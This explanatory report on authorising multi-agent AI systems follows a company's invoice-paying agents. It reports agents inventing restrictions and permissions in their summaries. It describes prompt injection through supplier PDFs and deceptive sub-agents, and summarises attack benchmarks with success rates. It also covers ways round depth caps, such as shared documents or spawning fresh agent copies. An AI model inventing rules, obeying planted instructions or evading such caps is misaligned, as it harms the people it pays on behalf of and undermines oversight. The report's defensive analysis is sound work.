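Agents invented fewer restrictions when Chu replaced one sentence of their standing instructions, "Some actions need approval", with an explanation of where approval requirements come from. Invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries in the tasks used for development, and from 1.8% to 0.3% in tasks that Chu had held back. The change had little effect on how often the agents asked for approvals that the ledger did require. So Ana's company might do better to tell its agents that approval rules come only from the registry than to give them a vague warning.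 Chu reports no similar reduction in invented permissions, which are the more dangerous error.

Ana's agents can fix this by keeping approvals out of the summary. An agent can instead record the approval's number, and the payment service can look up the original before it acts.

### How often do models obey planted instructions?

Chu's agents invented the permissions themselves, so the results don't show how often a model would obey an instruction that a supplier planted in a PDF. Demonstrations such as Unit 42's show only that an attack can work, not how often it would.

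Developers' general tests of whether models follow their rules cover more than hidden instructions. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test in which an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads a model's response along with the *Model Spec* and a set of criteria for the prompt, then scores compliance from 1 to 7. OpenAI checks the criteria against responses that people have labelled compliant or noncompliant. A model could have a high average score across many rules even if it did badly on hidden instructions.

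Ana's company could test its own system with a version of Chu's design. It would plant instructions in copies of old invoices, run the agents with a dummy payment service, and compare what they did with a list of what they had permission to do. It should also send instructions from a coordinator that the testers have misled, because an agent that ignores instructions in a supplier's invoice may still follow them when they come from a coordinator.

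Even a low rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction with probability p each time, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 invoices has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures could do better, but the company might also notice the first few attempts and block the sender.

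### Asking Ana directly

The payment service can ask Ana directly instead of relying on a relayed approval. It holds the payment and sends a request to an app on her phone that the agents can't read or control. She sees the supplier, the amount and the account number, and her answer goes straight back to the service.

The service should take these details from the payment it is about to make. If the coordinator wrote the description, Ana might read "usual monthly payment" and approve a transfer to a stranger. The service should also show her the account it paid last time. To check whether the change is genuine, she would have to call the supplier on a number the company already had, since whoever forged the invoice could have put their own number on it.

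The approval must then apply only to that payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which a separate program holds the credentials for the service. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the program carries out only the operation that matches it. The agent never receives the credentials, so it can't use Ana's approval for anything else.

These checks take time. If Ana is in a two-hour meeting, the payment waits until she is out. If the coordinator needs three answers and waits for each reply before asking the next question, the work could take most of a day. The coordinator should send all the questions it can at once and carry on with other invoices in the meantime. It shouldn't treat silence as approval, so if Ana doesn't reply, the payment should stay on hold.

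Approval fatigue is a more serious problem. Someone who receives many requests, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without reading them. If Ana's agents handled 300 invoices a month and she spent a minute on each, she would need five hours, and by the end she probably wouldn't be comparing account numbers very carefully. If the service asked her only about new suppliers and changed accounts, she might get ten requests and could check each one properly.

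The revised *Model Spec* contains an example very close to Ana's case. KIberblick reports that the agent in it pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a fault for a model to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

People can make some of these decisions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents. Users define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check takes place before the agents act. Zhou and Zhang cover several research systems with similar aims. One lets users make reusable decisions to allow an action, refuse it or ask. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and sends only the remaining requests to an assistant program, which can consult the user. A third, Prudentia, steers the agent towards plans that need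 fewer approvals.

Some systems go further and predict what the user would decide. This saves more time, but neither a prediction that Ana would approve nor the coordinator's report that she did is an approval. Software can reasonably predict which folder she wants an invoice in, but it should still ask her about a change of bank account.

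## How is authority narrowed as it is passed on?

The harm a bad instruction can do depends on the authority of the agent that obeys it. In the examples so far, whoever wrote each delegation had to remember to make it narrower than the last. A company can instead have software calculate each agent's scope by a fixed rule.

Under this rule, a sub-agent may do only what its delegator's scope and its own role both allow. The role lists what the company lets that kind of agent do, no matter whom it works for. Suppose that in April, Ana lets the coordinator read invoices and pay suppliers up to €2,000 in total. The invoice agent's role covers reading invoices and editing the ledger.

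Coordinator's scope: {read invoices, pay up to €2,000}

Invoice agent's role: {read invoices, edit the ledger}

Invoice agent's scope: {read invoices}

The invoice agent gets only the rights that are in both the coordinator's scope and its own role. It can't make payments because its role doesn't include them, and it can't edit the ledger because the coordinator doesn't have that right. If the software copied the coordinator's whole scope, the invoice agent could make payments. If it used only the role, the coordinator could get the ledger changed by asking the invoice agent, which is the confused deputy problem again. A right lost at one hand-off can't return later in the chain, even if a later role includes it.

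*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) builds a security model for agents on this rule. Software outside the language model calculates the intersection, so an agent can't argue for a larger scope. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) uses a slightly different rule. The giver requests a scope for the sub-agent, and a central service refuses the whole request if any part of it exceeds what the giver has. If the coordinator requested ledger access for the invoice agent, Muruaga's software would trim the request and let the work continue, while Patil's would reject it, which would make the mistake visible.

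### When is one scope smaller than another?

Software can only intersect scopes if it can compare them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". A program can only determine this if it has data showing that case 123 is a support record. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation as a kind of contract, leaves each field of work to define which scopes are narrower than others. Ana's company would have to record that the April folder is inside the finance folder, and that "pay up to €2,000" and "pay known suppliers" combine into paying known suppliers up to €2,000.

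The way a company writes down its scopes can also create rights by accident. Muruaga divides a scope into four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the agent may not perform. At each hand-off, the software intersects R, A and D and takes the union of the bans in X. But separate sets don't record which action goes with which resource. Suppose an agent may read invoices and edit orders. R then contains invoices and orders, and A contains reading and editing, so the sets would also let the agent edit invoices. Muruaga provides an optional map that pairs each action with its permitted resources, and a company with scopes like these would need to use it.

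Sometimes the intersection leaves an agent with too little authority to do its job. In that case, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from someone who has the missing authority. If the invoice agent needs to edit the ledger, the finance director could give it a separate delegation, and the registry would show that the right didn't come through Ana.

Narrowing authority at every hand-off is still more a recommendation than a common practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it, along with a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that agent systems often pass on authority without explicitly narrowing it. It describes the case for narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

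### Three agents with €2,000 each

The intersection rule limits each agent's authority to what its giver holds, but it doesn't limit the total authority of the giver's sub-agents. If the coordinator appoints three agents whose roles include payments, each can receive authority to spend up to €2,000. None has more authority than the coordinator, but together they can spend up to €6,000.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain why restricted tokens don't stop agents from overspending a shared budget. An agent can use a permission to read without using it up, but spending leaves less money for the other agents. If someone copies a token to two agents without widening what it permits, both can still try to spend the last euro.

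The simplest solution is to divide the money. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than their giver's:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve. With a 10% reserve, the coordinator would keep €200 and give each payment agent €600. None of them could then pay a €700 invoice, even though nobody had spent anything. Their scheme therefore returns unspent money to a shared pool when an agent finishes. If the first agent spends only €100, its other €500 joins the reserve, and the coordinator can give another agent the extra €100 it needs to pay the invoice.

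Ye and Tan tested their rule on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing a budget for the text they processed. The allocations never exceeded the total. In one trial, though, an agent with a budget of 40,000 units of text used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software can measure how much a model call used only when the call ends. Payments are easier to control, since the payment service can check the amount before it sends the money.

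The agents could instead draw on a single balance, which avoids leaving money unused in separate shares. But then two agents can check the balance at the same moment, both see €2,000, and both spend it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error with agents sharing a counter. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock to make them take turns, and in none of the 30 runs with one. Khan also collected 110 bug reports and feature requests about the cost of running agents, and put 11 in this category. Khan searched for projects with cost problems, so the collection shows that the error recurs but not how common it is.

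### Reserving money before spending it

Payment systems can prevent this race by setting money aside before they authorise a payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the Authority Protocol, a design from the identity and payments company ChainIT. In its example, an agent has $5,000 left to spend this month and submits two payments of $4,000 at once. A ledger processes them one at a time. It reserves $4,000 for the first and refuses the second, because only $1,000 remains.

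The protocol issues a credential only after the ledger has reserved the money, and the credential works once, for that exact payment. If a person has to approve the payment, the ledger reserves the money first, so no other agent can use it while the person decides. Blackburn and colleagues, who are executives at ChainIT, describe how the protocol should work but report no measurements of how well it does.

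Knowing when to release a reservation is harder. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which two agents, A and B, may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's delayed payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

A longer timeout wouldn't fix this, because a payment that failed and a payment whose confirmation is late look the same from outside. Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment service either confirms the payment or proves that it can no longer happen. Their accounts must always satisfy this equation:

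available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

If Ana's agents have spent €900 of the €2,000 and don't know whether a €400 payment went through, they have €700 available. If nobody can find out whether it went through, the company has to count the €400 against the budget, even if the money never left the bank.

Zhu and Wang also prove that agents that lose contact with each other can't safely keep spending from the same balance. Each agent must already have its own share or wait for the connection to return. Their guarantees hold only if every payment goes through the controlled service. They tested the design with an exhaustive search of small cases and with simulated crashes, but not in a working payment system.

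### Two permissions that add up to a leak

Shared budgets don't help when the danger comes from combining different actions. The invoice agent might reasonably need to read confidential supplier contracts to check prices, and to email suppliers about missing invoices. A hidden instruction in an invoice could make the agent email one supplier's contract to a competitor, and a system that checks each action separately would allow both the reading and the emailing.

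Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document needn't include permission to transmit it. One way to enforce the difference is to track where each piece of information goes. Muruaga uses a simpler method and bans certain pairs of actions within a session. The software records the types of action the agents have taken and refuses any action that would complete a banned pair. If "read confidential" and "send outside the company" form such a pair, an agent that has read a contract can't send an external email.

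The method is blunt because it ignores what the email says. After reading one contract, the invoice agent couldn't even ask a supplier for a missing invoice until the session ended. The ban also applies in the opposite order, so an agent that had already emailed a supplier couldn't open a contract. If a task needs both actions, a company can lift the ban before the session starts, but the task then loses the protection.

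Some leaks take more than two steps. For example, an agent could read a contract, copy the text into an ordinary file and send the file to a colleague. Each pair of these actions might be permitted on its own, so Muruaga also allows bans on longer sequences.

Different agents might also carry out the steps. If the reader opens the contract and the invoice agent sends the email, neither agent's own history would show anything wrong. Muruaga keeps one history for the whole session. In other designs, a sub-agent has its own history. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) leaves open how much of that history should pass back to the agent that assigned the task, but recommends passing back at least the highest sensitivity level of the data the sub-agent handled.

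Even a shared history has gaps. If two agents act at the same moment, one could read the file while the other sends it, so the software has to decide on their actions one at a time. An attacker could also read the file in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga tried this, and the software allowed it because each session starts with an empty history.

### Why reachable damage can't grow along a chain

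Muruaga uses narrowed scopes, banned combinations and six ceilings. The ceilings are set when a session begins, and a hand-off can lower them but not raise them.

| Ceiling | What it could limit for Ana's agents |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How far the invoice work can pass from agent to agent |
| Cumulative blast radius | The total potential damage from the resources they use |
| Irreversible effects | The number of payments or deletions |
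| Sensitivity class | The most confidential data they may handle |
| Cross-domain composition | Mixing work from different areas, such as payments and staff records |
| Compute cost | The bill for running the agents |

Blast radius is a measure of potential damage. The company gives each resource a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer's personal record 0.72. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits within what remains of its blast-radius budget:

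reachable(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i)}

Here, i is the agent's position in the chain, R(i) is the set of resources in its scope, and r is any resource. The next table applies Muruaga's default reduction of 30% at each hand-off. In this example, the coordinator starts with a ceiling of 1, the chain has already used 0.10, and all three agents have the three example resources in their scopes.

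| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Remaining | Still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Calendar entry, team document, customer record |
| Invoice agent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Calendar entry, team document |
| Reader | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.39 | Calendar entry |

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent cannot reach any resource that the agent delegating to it cannot reach. The sub-agent's scope contains only resources that are also in the delegating agent's scope. Its budget ceiling is no higher and it inherits the amount already used, so its remaining budget is no larger, and any resource that fits within that budget also fits within the delegating agent's. The same argument applies at every hand-off, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

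The proof assumes that the company's software narrows every scope, scores resources consistently and keeps track of the budget, including after the hand-off. If the coordinator used another 0.50 after appointing the invoice agent, it would have 0.40 left. Unless the software also updated the invoice agent's budget, the invoice agent would still have 0.60 and could reach more than the coordinator.

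The theorem covers a single chain. It doesn't limit the total damage by several sub-agents of the same coordinator, which is another form of the €6,000 problem. Three invoice agents with 0.60 each could use 1.80 between them unless the software also made them share a budget.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the possible damage shrinks with each delegation. If a company sets no reduction and gives every role the same broad scope, the tenth agent in the chain can reach as much as the first. The limit applies only to what an agent can do itself. A reader agent that can't make payments can still deceive a coordinator that can, as the research assistant did in Unit 42's demonstration.

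### What Muruaga's tests show

Muruaga reports 3,154 test cases, but they measure different things.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted delegation chains | 99 | The expected decision every time |
| InjecAgent, a public set of attacks | 1,054 | Data theft 0%, other direct harm 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, another public set | 400 | 15% of attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, with attack calls inserted | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded, none of them exfiltration |
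| AgentDojo, ordinary usefulness | 949 | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points lower |
| Muruaga's own attacks and controls | 43 | 23 of 24 attack variants blocked |

The total includes both 609 attack cases and 949 usefulness cases, which measure whether agents can still do their jobs. The two sets overlap because both come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

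In Muruaga's attack test on AgentDojo, the test software waited until the agent had made one legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call directly instead of relying on a hidden instruction to trick the model. This simulates a model that doesn't resist the attack, so a good result can't be due to the model's resistance. But the test covers only one pattern of attack. A real attacker could spread the harmful steps over many turns or change tactics after a refusal.

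Exfiltration attacks, which send data or money to the attacker, succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the defence, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. This shows that the software reliably enforces a ban once somebody has written it, but not that a company would think of every ban it needs. When Muruaga removed a single banned pair in the InjecAgent test, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

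Other kinds of attack were harder to stop. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still worked, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's real task. In two of them, the attacker changed a scheduled payment when the user had asked for the same type of change. Ana's company would face the same problem if an agent with permission to update payments entered the wrong account number. The 60.4% figure for direct harm in InjecAgent has a similar cause, because a ban on combinations can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action.

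Muruaga measured the loss of usefulness by counting how many of the users' tasks the agents completed. The success rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. The simulation leaves out the delays and occasional mistakes a real person would add. The effect differed greatly between types of task. With simulated approval, the success rate barely fell for travel tasks, but for banking tasks, the closest of the four types to Ana's work, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, a loss of about one in seven of the tasks the agents could do before.

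Muruaga compared the model with Progent, a simpler defence that applies written rules to individual tool calls, on the AgentDojo tasks where both could run. Both stopped every attack, and Progent's agents completed slightly more of their tasks. This makes it hard to attribute the lack of successful attacks to the more elaborate model, and carefully written rules may be a better explanation.

AgentDojo also tests one agent with a set of tools, so its results don't show how well narrowing works between agents. The evidence for that comes from Muruaga's 99 scripted chains, which had depths of 2 to 8. Muruaga counts the user's hand-off to the first agent, so these depths probably correspond to 1 to 7 in the count used here. The software correctly allowed 23 cases and correctly refused 76. This shows that the program follows its own rules over several hand-offs, much as Prakash's 600 attempts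 did for tokens. It doesn't show how often real agents try to exceed their scope, or whether longer chains are more dangerous.

### Can software check that a task keeps its purpose?

Ana's agents could stay within their scopes and budgets and still do something she didn't want. Patil's SentinelAgent, a design for US federal agencies, includes a separate check for this. It defines seven properties that a delegation chain should have. Patil calls six deterministic, meaning fixed rules decide whether each holds, and says the seventh, preservation of intent, is probabilistic.

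| Property | How the software checks it |
|---|---|
| Authority never widens | Compares two lists of permitted actions |
| Policy rules carry over | Confirms that every original rule is still there |
| Every action leads back to a person | Follows linked records to the start of the chain |
| A detected violation can't spread far | Checks high-risk tools on every use, medium-risk tools at intervals and low-risk tools in later audits |
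| Agents make only permitted calls | Compares each call with a list |
| Agents return only permitted types of output | Compares the output's label with a list |
| The task keeps its original intent (probabilistic) | Uses a keyword filter and a language model's judgement |

A deterministic decision can still be wrong. If the list of permitted calls is too broad, the software will allow a harmful call every time. Patil used a program to check 2.7 million possible states of the design and found no violation of the six rules. The search covered a simplified model of the system, so the working code could still contain errors.

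Intent is harder to check than a list of permissions. A program can confirm that {read invoices} is contained in {read invoices, pay up to €2,000}, but it has no comparable operation for deciding whether "confirm the supplier's new account" is part of "settle the April invoices". Confirming the account could mean calling the supplier or replacing the old account number in the company's records.

Patil gives eight such examples from government work. "Prepare demographic analysis of service utilization" could be a request to plan resources or to profile people unfairly. A standard model for comparing the meaning of sentences detected no contradiction with the original task in any of the eight, and a version trained on government examples detected none in six of them. Patil argues that no fixed procedure can classify every instruction correctly unless people write instructions in a restricted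 formal language. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Patil acknowledges that this is only an analogy, because an instruction in English is not a computer program. The examples are more convincing, since they show that the necessary information may be missing from the text.

Muruaga avoids this difficulty by having the user's side declare the intended task in advance as a list of permitted resources and actions. Software can check actions against this list exactly, but it does not check what the user meant, so redirecting a scheduled payment to the wrong account could pass as part of the task.

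Intent also needs a different check from scope when a task is handed off several times. If the reader's scope is inside the invoice agent's, and the invoice agent's is inside the coordinator's, the reader's is also inside the coordinator's. But tasks can drift from the original request even when each makes some sense given the one before. Settling an invoice might reasonably involve finding out why a supplier changed banks, which might involve looking into the supplier's finances, which might involve collecting information about its director, although Ana didn't ask anyone to investigate a director. SentinelAgent therefore compares each new task with the user's original request instead of with the previous agent's version of it.

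In Patil's tests of the intent check, the standard model detected 1.7% of malicious instructions. After training on 190 government examples, it detected 88.3%, but that figure comes from cross-validation, in which Patil repeatedly trained the model on part of those examples and tested it on the rest. The trained model alone also raised false alarms on 12.3% of harmless instructions. The intent check caught only 13% of carefully reworded attacks.

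The complete system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless cases. However, the limits on calls and outputs achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil wrote both the defence and the benchmark, and designed each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges that an attack would get through if it used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and had an innocent description. An instruction to "confirm the supplier's new account" could be such an attack if the agent had permission to update supplier records.

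## How does a cap on delegation depth work?

A depth cap ends a chain of delegation after a fixed number of hand-offs. Narrowing limits what each agent in the chain may do, but not how long the chain can become. The invoice agent could give a reader agent its right to read one folder, the reader agent could pass the same right to another agent, and so on, without any of them exceeding its authority.

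### Counting up and counting down

Software can apply a cap by counting up or by counting down. To count up, it records each agent's depth and adds one whenever that agent delegates. If D is the cap, the software refuses a delegation when:

depth(giver) + 1 > D

To count down, it attaches to each delegation the number of hand-offs that remain. A new delegation must have a lower number than its parent, and the number can't go below zero:

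0 ≤ remaining(new) ≤ remaining(parent) − 1

Suppose Ana's company sets a cap of 1.

| Hand-off | Counting up | Counting down | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to coordinator | Depth 0 | 1 hand-off remains | Allowed |
| Coordinator to invoice agent | 0 + 1 = 1, within the cap | 1 − 1 = 0 remain | Allowed |
| Invoice agent to reader | 1 + 1 = 2, over the cap | None left | Refused |

Counting up and counting down give the same answers as long as every agent passes on exactly one hand-off fewer than it received. But with counting down, an agent can pass on fewer. Even under a cap of 5, the coordinator could give the invoice agent a count of 0, because comparing invoices with orders shouldn't need further help. A company that counts up can get the same result by not giving the invoice agent a delegation tool. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of the Claude Code manual, suggests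 this for a reviewer agent that should only read.

Counting up makes it easier to change the cap. In OpenClaw, sessions that are already running gain or lose the tools for creating sub-agents when someone changes the setting. With counting down, existing delegations keep their numbers until someone replaces them. But an outside firm can check a countdown without knowing the company's cap or where its count started.

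BIAN's registry counts down, but the sample request in its documentation leaves the constraints empty, so anyone building such a registry must decide what a missing count means. Zero is the safe choice, because if a missing count meant "no limit", an agent could escape the cap by omitting it.

Web security has used a countdown like this since the 1990s. When Ana's browser connects to her bank, it checks a chain of X.509 certificates, where each certificate is one organisation vouching for another's public key. A certificate authority can vouch for a second authority, which vouches for the bank's website. The first authority's certificate may include a path-length limit, which is the number of further authorities allowed below it. An authority with a limit of 0 can certify websites but not other authorities. Authorities lower in the chain can tighten the limit but not loosen it. The browser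 counts the authorities itself, so it doesn't have to rely on each one to obey the limit.

### Off-by-one errors

A path-length limit does not count the website's own certificate, so a limit of 0 still allows one more certificate in the chain. A count of 0 remaining hand-offs, however, allows no more agents. Differences like this cause errors when people copy a number from one system to another.

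Suppose the outside scanning firm counts the first agent in a chain as 1 and recommends a cap of 2 to allow one hand-off. Ana's company copies the 2 into software that counts the coordinator as 0. The invoice agent can now appoint the reader, since 1 + 1 is not more than 2. If the scanning firm copied the company's cap of 1, its software wouldn't let the coordinator delegate at all.

A programmer can make the same mistake within a single system. If the software refuses only when the giver's depth is greater than the cap, the invoice agent, at depth 1 under a cap of 1, can still delegate to the reader. The software also has to refuse when the giver's depth equals the cap. *delegation.rs*, a file in agentzero_core, an open code library for building agents, does this and includes an automated test in which an agent at depth 3 tries to delegate under a cap of 3.

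To check its cap, Ana's company should test that the coordinator can appoint the invoice agent and that the invoice agent cannot appoint the reader. If it tested only the second case, software that refused every delegation would pass.

Published caps can mislead for the same reason. AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026) is a chapter of AIAM-1, a draft specification for managing the identity and access of agents. It requires every system to define and publish a maximum depth, which must be set explicitly rather than result from some other limit. The chapter doesn't specify where to start counting, so two companies could both publish "3" and allow different numbers of hand-offs.

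### Where does the check have to sit?

The simplest way to set a cap is to write "do not delegate further" in the agent's instructions, but hidden text in a document the agent reads, such as a supplier's PDF, could override that instruction. *Overlaying Governance* argues that instructions alone can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools, and that fixed rules outside the model should enforce the limits.

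Ana's company could put the check in any of three places. The registry can refuse to record a delegation that exceeds the cap. The authorisation server can refuse to issue a token for it. Or a gateway, a program that carries all the messages between agents, can refuse to deliver the task. In each case, the reader must be unable to start work without passing the check.

When all the agents run inside one product, the product can enforce the cap by controlling the tool that creates sub-agents. Claude Code removes this tool from most sub-agents at the depth limit. A fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation, still has the tool in its list at the limit, but the tool returns an error. Removing the tool keeps the model from wasting time trying to use it.

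The check also has to cover every way of creating an agent. Claude Code can run a sub-agent in the background, or in the foreground while the main conversation waits for it. When Claude Code first allowed sub-agents to create sub-agents of their own, its cap applied only to background ones. Foreground sub-agents could create chains of any length until Anthropic fixed the error in June 2026, according to release notes reproduced by Matins (2026).

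The depth count has to come from a reliable source. In agentzero_core, the checking function uses whatever depth the request contains. The check works if trusted software fills in that number, but a requesting agent that could fill it in could write 0 every time.

Some services don't let the customer add the check. In OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to build their own products, OpenAI's servers create the sub-agents. A developer can add a message asking the model not to create any unless the user requests them, but nothing enforces this. The developer's own software runs some of the tools the agents call, and each agent has a name that shows its position, such as "/root/reviewer/tester". The software could therefore refuse to run tools for any agent more than one level below the root. The deeper agents would still exist, but they couldn't use those tools.

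The toolkit in Microsoft's tutorial similarly lets a company write rules about what agents at each depth may do, though it doesn't limit the length of a chain by default. In the tutorial's example, only an agent at depth 0 may release software to customers. Ana's company could likewise allow long chains for reading documents and let only the coordinator make payments.

### How the counter ends a loop

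Two agents can keep delegating the same problem to each other. Suppose the coordinator asks the invoice agent why an invoice doesn't match its order. The invoice agent can't find the order and asks the coordinator to look for it. The coordinator decides that finding orders is the invoice agent's job and delegates the task back.

With a cap of 3, the invoice agent receives the first task at depth 1, the coordinator receives the second at depth 2, and the invoice agent receives the third at depth 3. The software refuses the fourth hand-off. A countdown from 3 would reach 0 after the third hand-off, with the same result. No loop can continue forever, because a whole number that falls by at least one at each hand-off must reach zero.

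This works only if the software records depth for each delegation, not for each agent. The coordinator has depth 0 in the task Ana gave it, but depth 2 in the task that came back from the invoice agent. If the software looked up the coordinator in a list of agents and found "depth 0", the count would restart each time the task came back, and the loop would never end.

The counter ends a loop without detecting it, so the agents in this example still waste two hand-offs. The software could also block hand-offs to any agent already in the chain. That would stop the loop at the second hand-off, but it would also stop the invoice agent from delegating a reasonable question to the coordinator. A depth counter would also stop a loop in which each agent creates a new copy of the other, but this check would miss it because every copy would have a different identifier.

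Agents can also loop by sending messages without creating new delegations, which a depth cap can't limit. In OpenAI's Responses API, one agent can assign more work to an existing agent without either moving deeper in the tree. Claude's desktop app has a separate limit for messages between a user's sessions. Since November 9, 2026, a session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type again, up from 10 (Anthropic's release notes).

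### Hand-offs through documents and tickets

A depth counter goes up only when software detects a hand-off. If the invoice agent can't appoint the reader, it could still write "extract the bank details from these scans" in a shared file. A reader appointed by someone else might then open the file and do the work. The registry would have no record that the invoice agent assigned the work, and the reader's depth would not change.

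Shared storage is common because agents working on the same project often need the same files. In OpenAI's Agents API, another service for developers, a coordinator and its sub-agents share one set of files whenever they have a working environment. The agents in OpenAI's July test also handed out work through shared storage.

People can use documents in the same way. AEGIS describes a case from a study by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" in a document the outsider could edit. The agent later followed instructions that appeared in the document. AEGIS treats this as an implicit delegation, because the agent had handed control of its rules to someone else without any record.

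Ana's company could require each ticket or file that assigns work to include a delegation number. The reader's software would look up the number in the registry and ignore any request without a valid one. The hand-off would then count toward the depth cap again. This works for a ticket system with a fixed form, but it is much harder to apply to ordinary documents, which can mix information and requests.

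An agent that can run commands could also get around the cap by starting a second copy of the agent program, which would begin at depth 0 unless the software passed the count along. The company would have to block that command or make the program register its parent when it starts.

### How many agents can a cap allow?

A cap limits the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If every agent may appoint b others and the cap is D, the greatest possible number of agents is:

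1 + b + b² + … + bᴰ

The first term is the coordinator, the second is the agents it appoints, and so on.

| Agents each may appoint (b) | Cap of 1 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 11,111 |

If each agent can appoint ten others, a cap of 2 allows 111 agents, almost as many as a cap of 4 allows when each can appoint three. A company that halves its cap but lets each agent appoint more helpers may therefore end up with about as many agents as before. If there is no limit on how many helpers each agent can appoint, even a cap of 1 allows any number of agents.

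Limits on the number of agents running at the same time help less than they seem to, because they don't limit the total. Suppose the coordinator may run three readers at once and each takes ten minutes. It could use 18 readers in an hour and 144 in an eight-hour day without breaking the limit. Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once by default, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total in a session. If Claude resumes a sub-agent that has already finished, the software doesn't check the limit, so the number running can go above 20.

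The effect of a limit also depends on whether it covers the whole tree or each agent separately. OpenAI's Responses API allows three active sub-agents by default across the whole tree, however deep it goes. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children by default. If a company set the depth cap to 5, the formula would give 3,906 agents, although OpenClaw also limits how many of an agent's children can execute at once.

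Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes what can happen without an effective limit. In one public bug report about Codex, a log showed 632 simultaneous entries within a single second, and the software created 248 sessions in two days. It used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. This is one user's report, which Vaughan relays on a personal blog, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. Codex now has an optional budget that all the agents in a session share, measured in the units of text the models process. (The industry also calls these units tokens, but they have nothing to do with the credentials described earlier.)

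A depth cap therefore needs companion limits on the total number of agents, their running time and their combined cost. The agents have to share the cost limit, as they shared Ana's payment budget. AEGIS also limits how fast agents can create others, to stop an agent from overwhelming the software that checks each request. It requires an agent to state why it needs a sub-agent and what authority the sub-agent will receive.

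### Limits in current products and specifications

Vendors have changed their limits several times in 2026. In June, Claude Code first let sub-agents create their own sub-agents, with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees," according to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in July Claude Code turned this nesting off by default and introduced the limit of 20 sub-agents running at once. By late November the default was three levels.

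In May, OpenAI's manual for Codex listed a default depth cap of 1. It warned that a higher cap could cause agents to delegate repeatedly, which would increase cost, delay and the load on the user's computer. A Chinese edition from September lists no depth setting, only a limit on how many sub-agents can be open at once. It doesn't explain whether the old setting still works, so a company that relies on a Codex cap should test it on the version it runs.

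| Product or specification | Depth limit, as counted here | Companion limits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 by default | 20 running at once, no limit on the total | Runaway trees of agents (given for the original cap of 5) |
| Codex, May manual | 1 by default | 6 open at once; 30 minutes per worker in batch jobs | Cost, delay, computer load and predictability |
| Codex, September manual | None listed | A limit on how many are open at once | None for depth |
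| OpenAI Responses API | None | 3 active at once by default | None for depth |
| OpenAI Agents API | None listed | 6 running at once by default | None for depth |
| OpenClaw | Adjustable setting | 5 active children per agent by default | Runaway growth from one agent (given for the limit on children) |
| agentzero_core | 3 by default, but 1 in practice | 10 rounds of work by default; optional budgets | Infinite chains |
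| AEGIS AIAM-1 | Each system must set and publish one | Rate limits on creating sub-agents | Overload of the checking software |
| BIAN | Set by the remaining-hops count | Optional spending limit | None |

The number in a configuration file may not be the actual limit, as the agentzero_core row shows. The default cap is 3, but other code in the same file removes the delegation tool from every sub-agent, so a sub-agent at depth 1 can't delegate no matter how high the company sets the cap.

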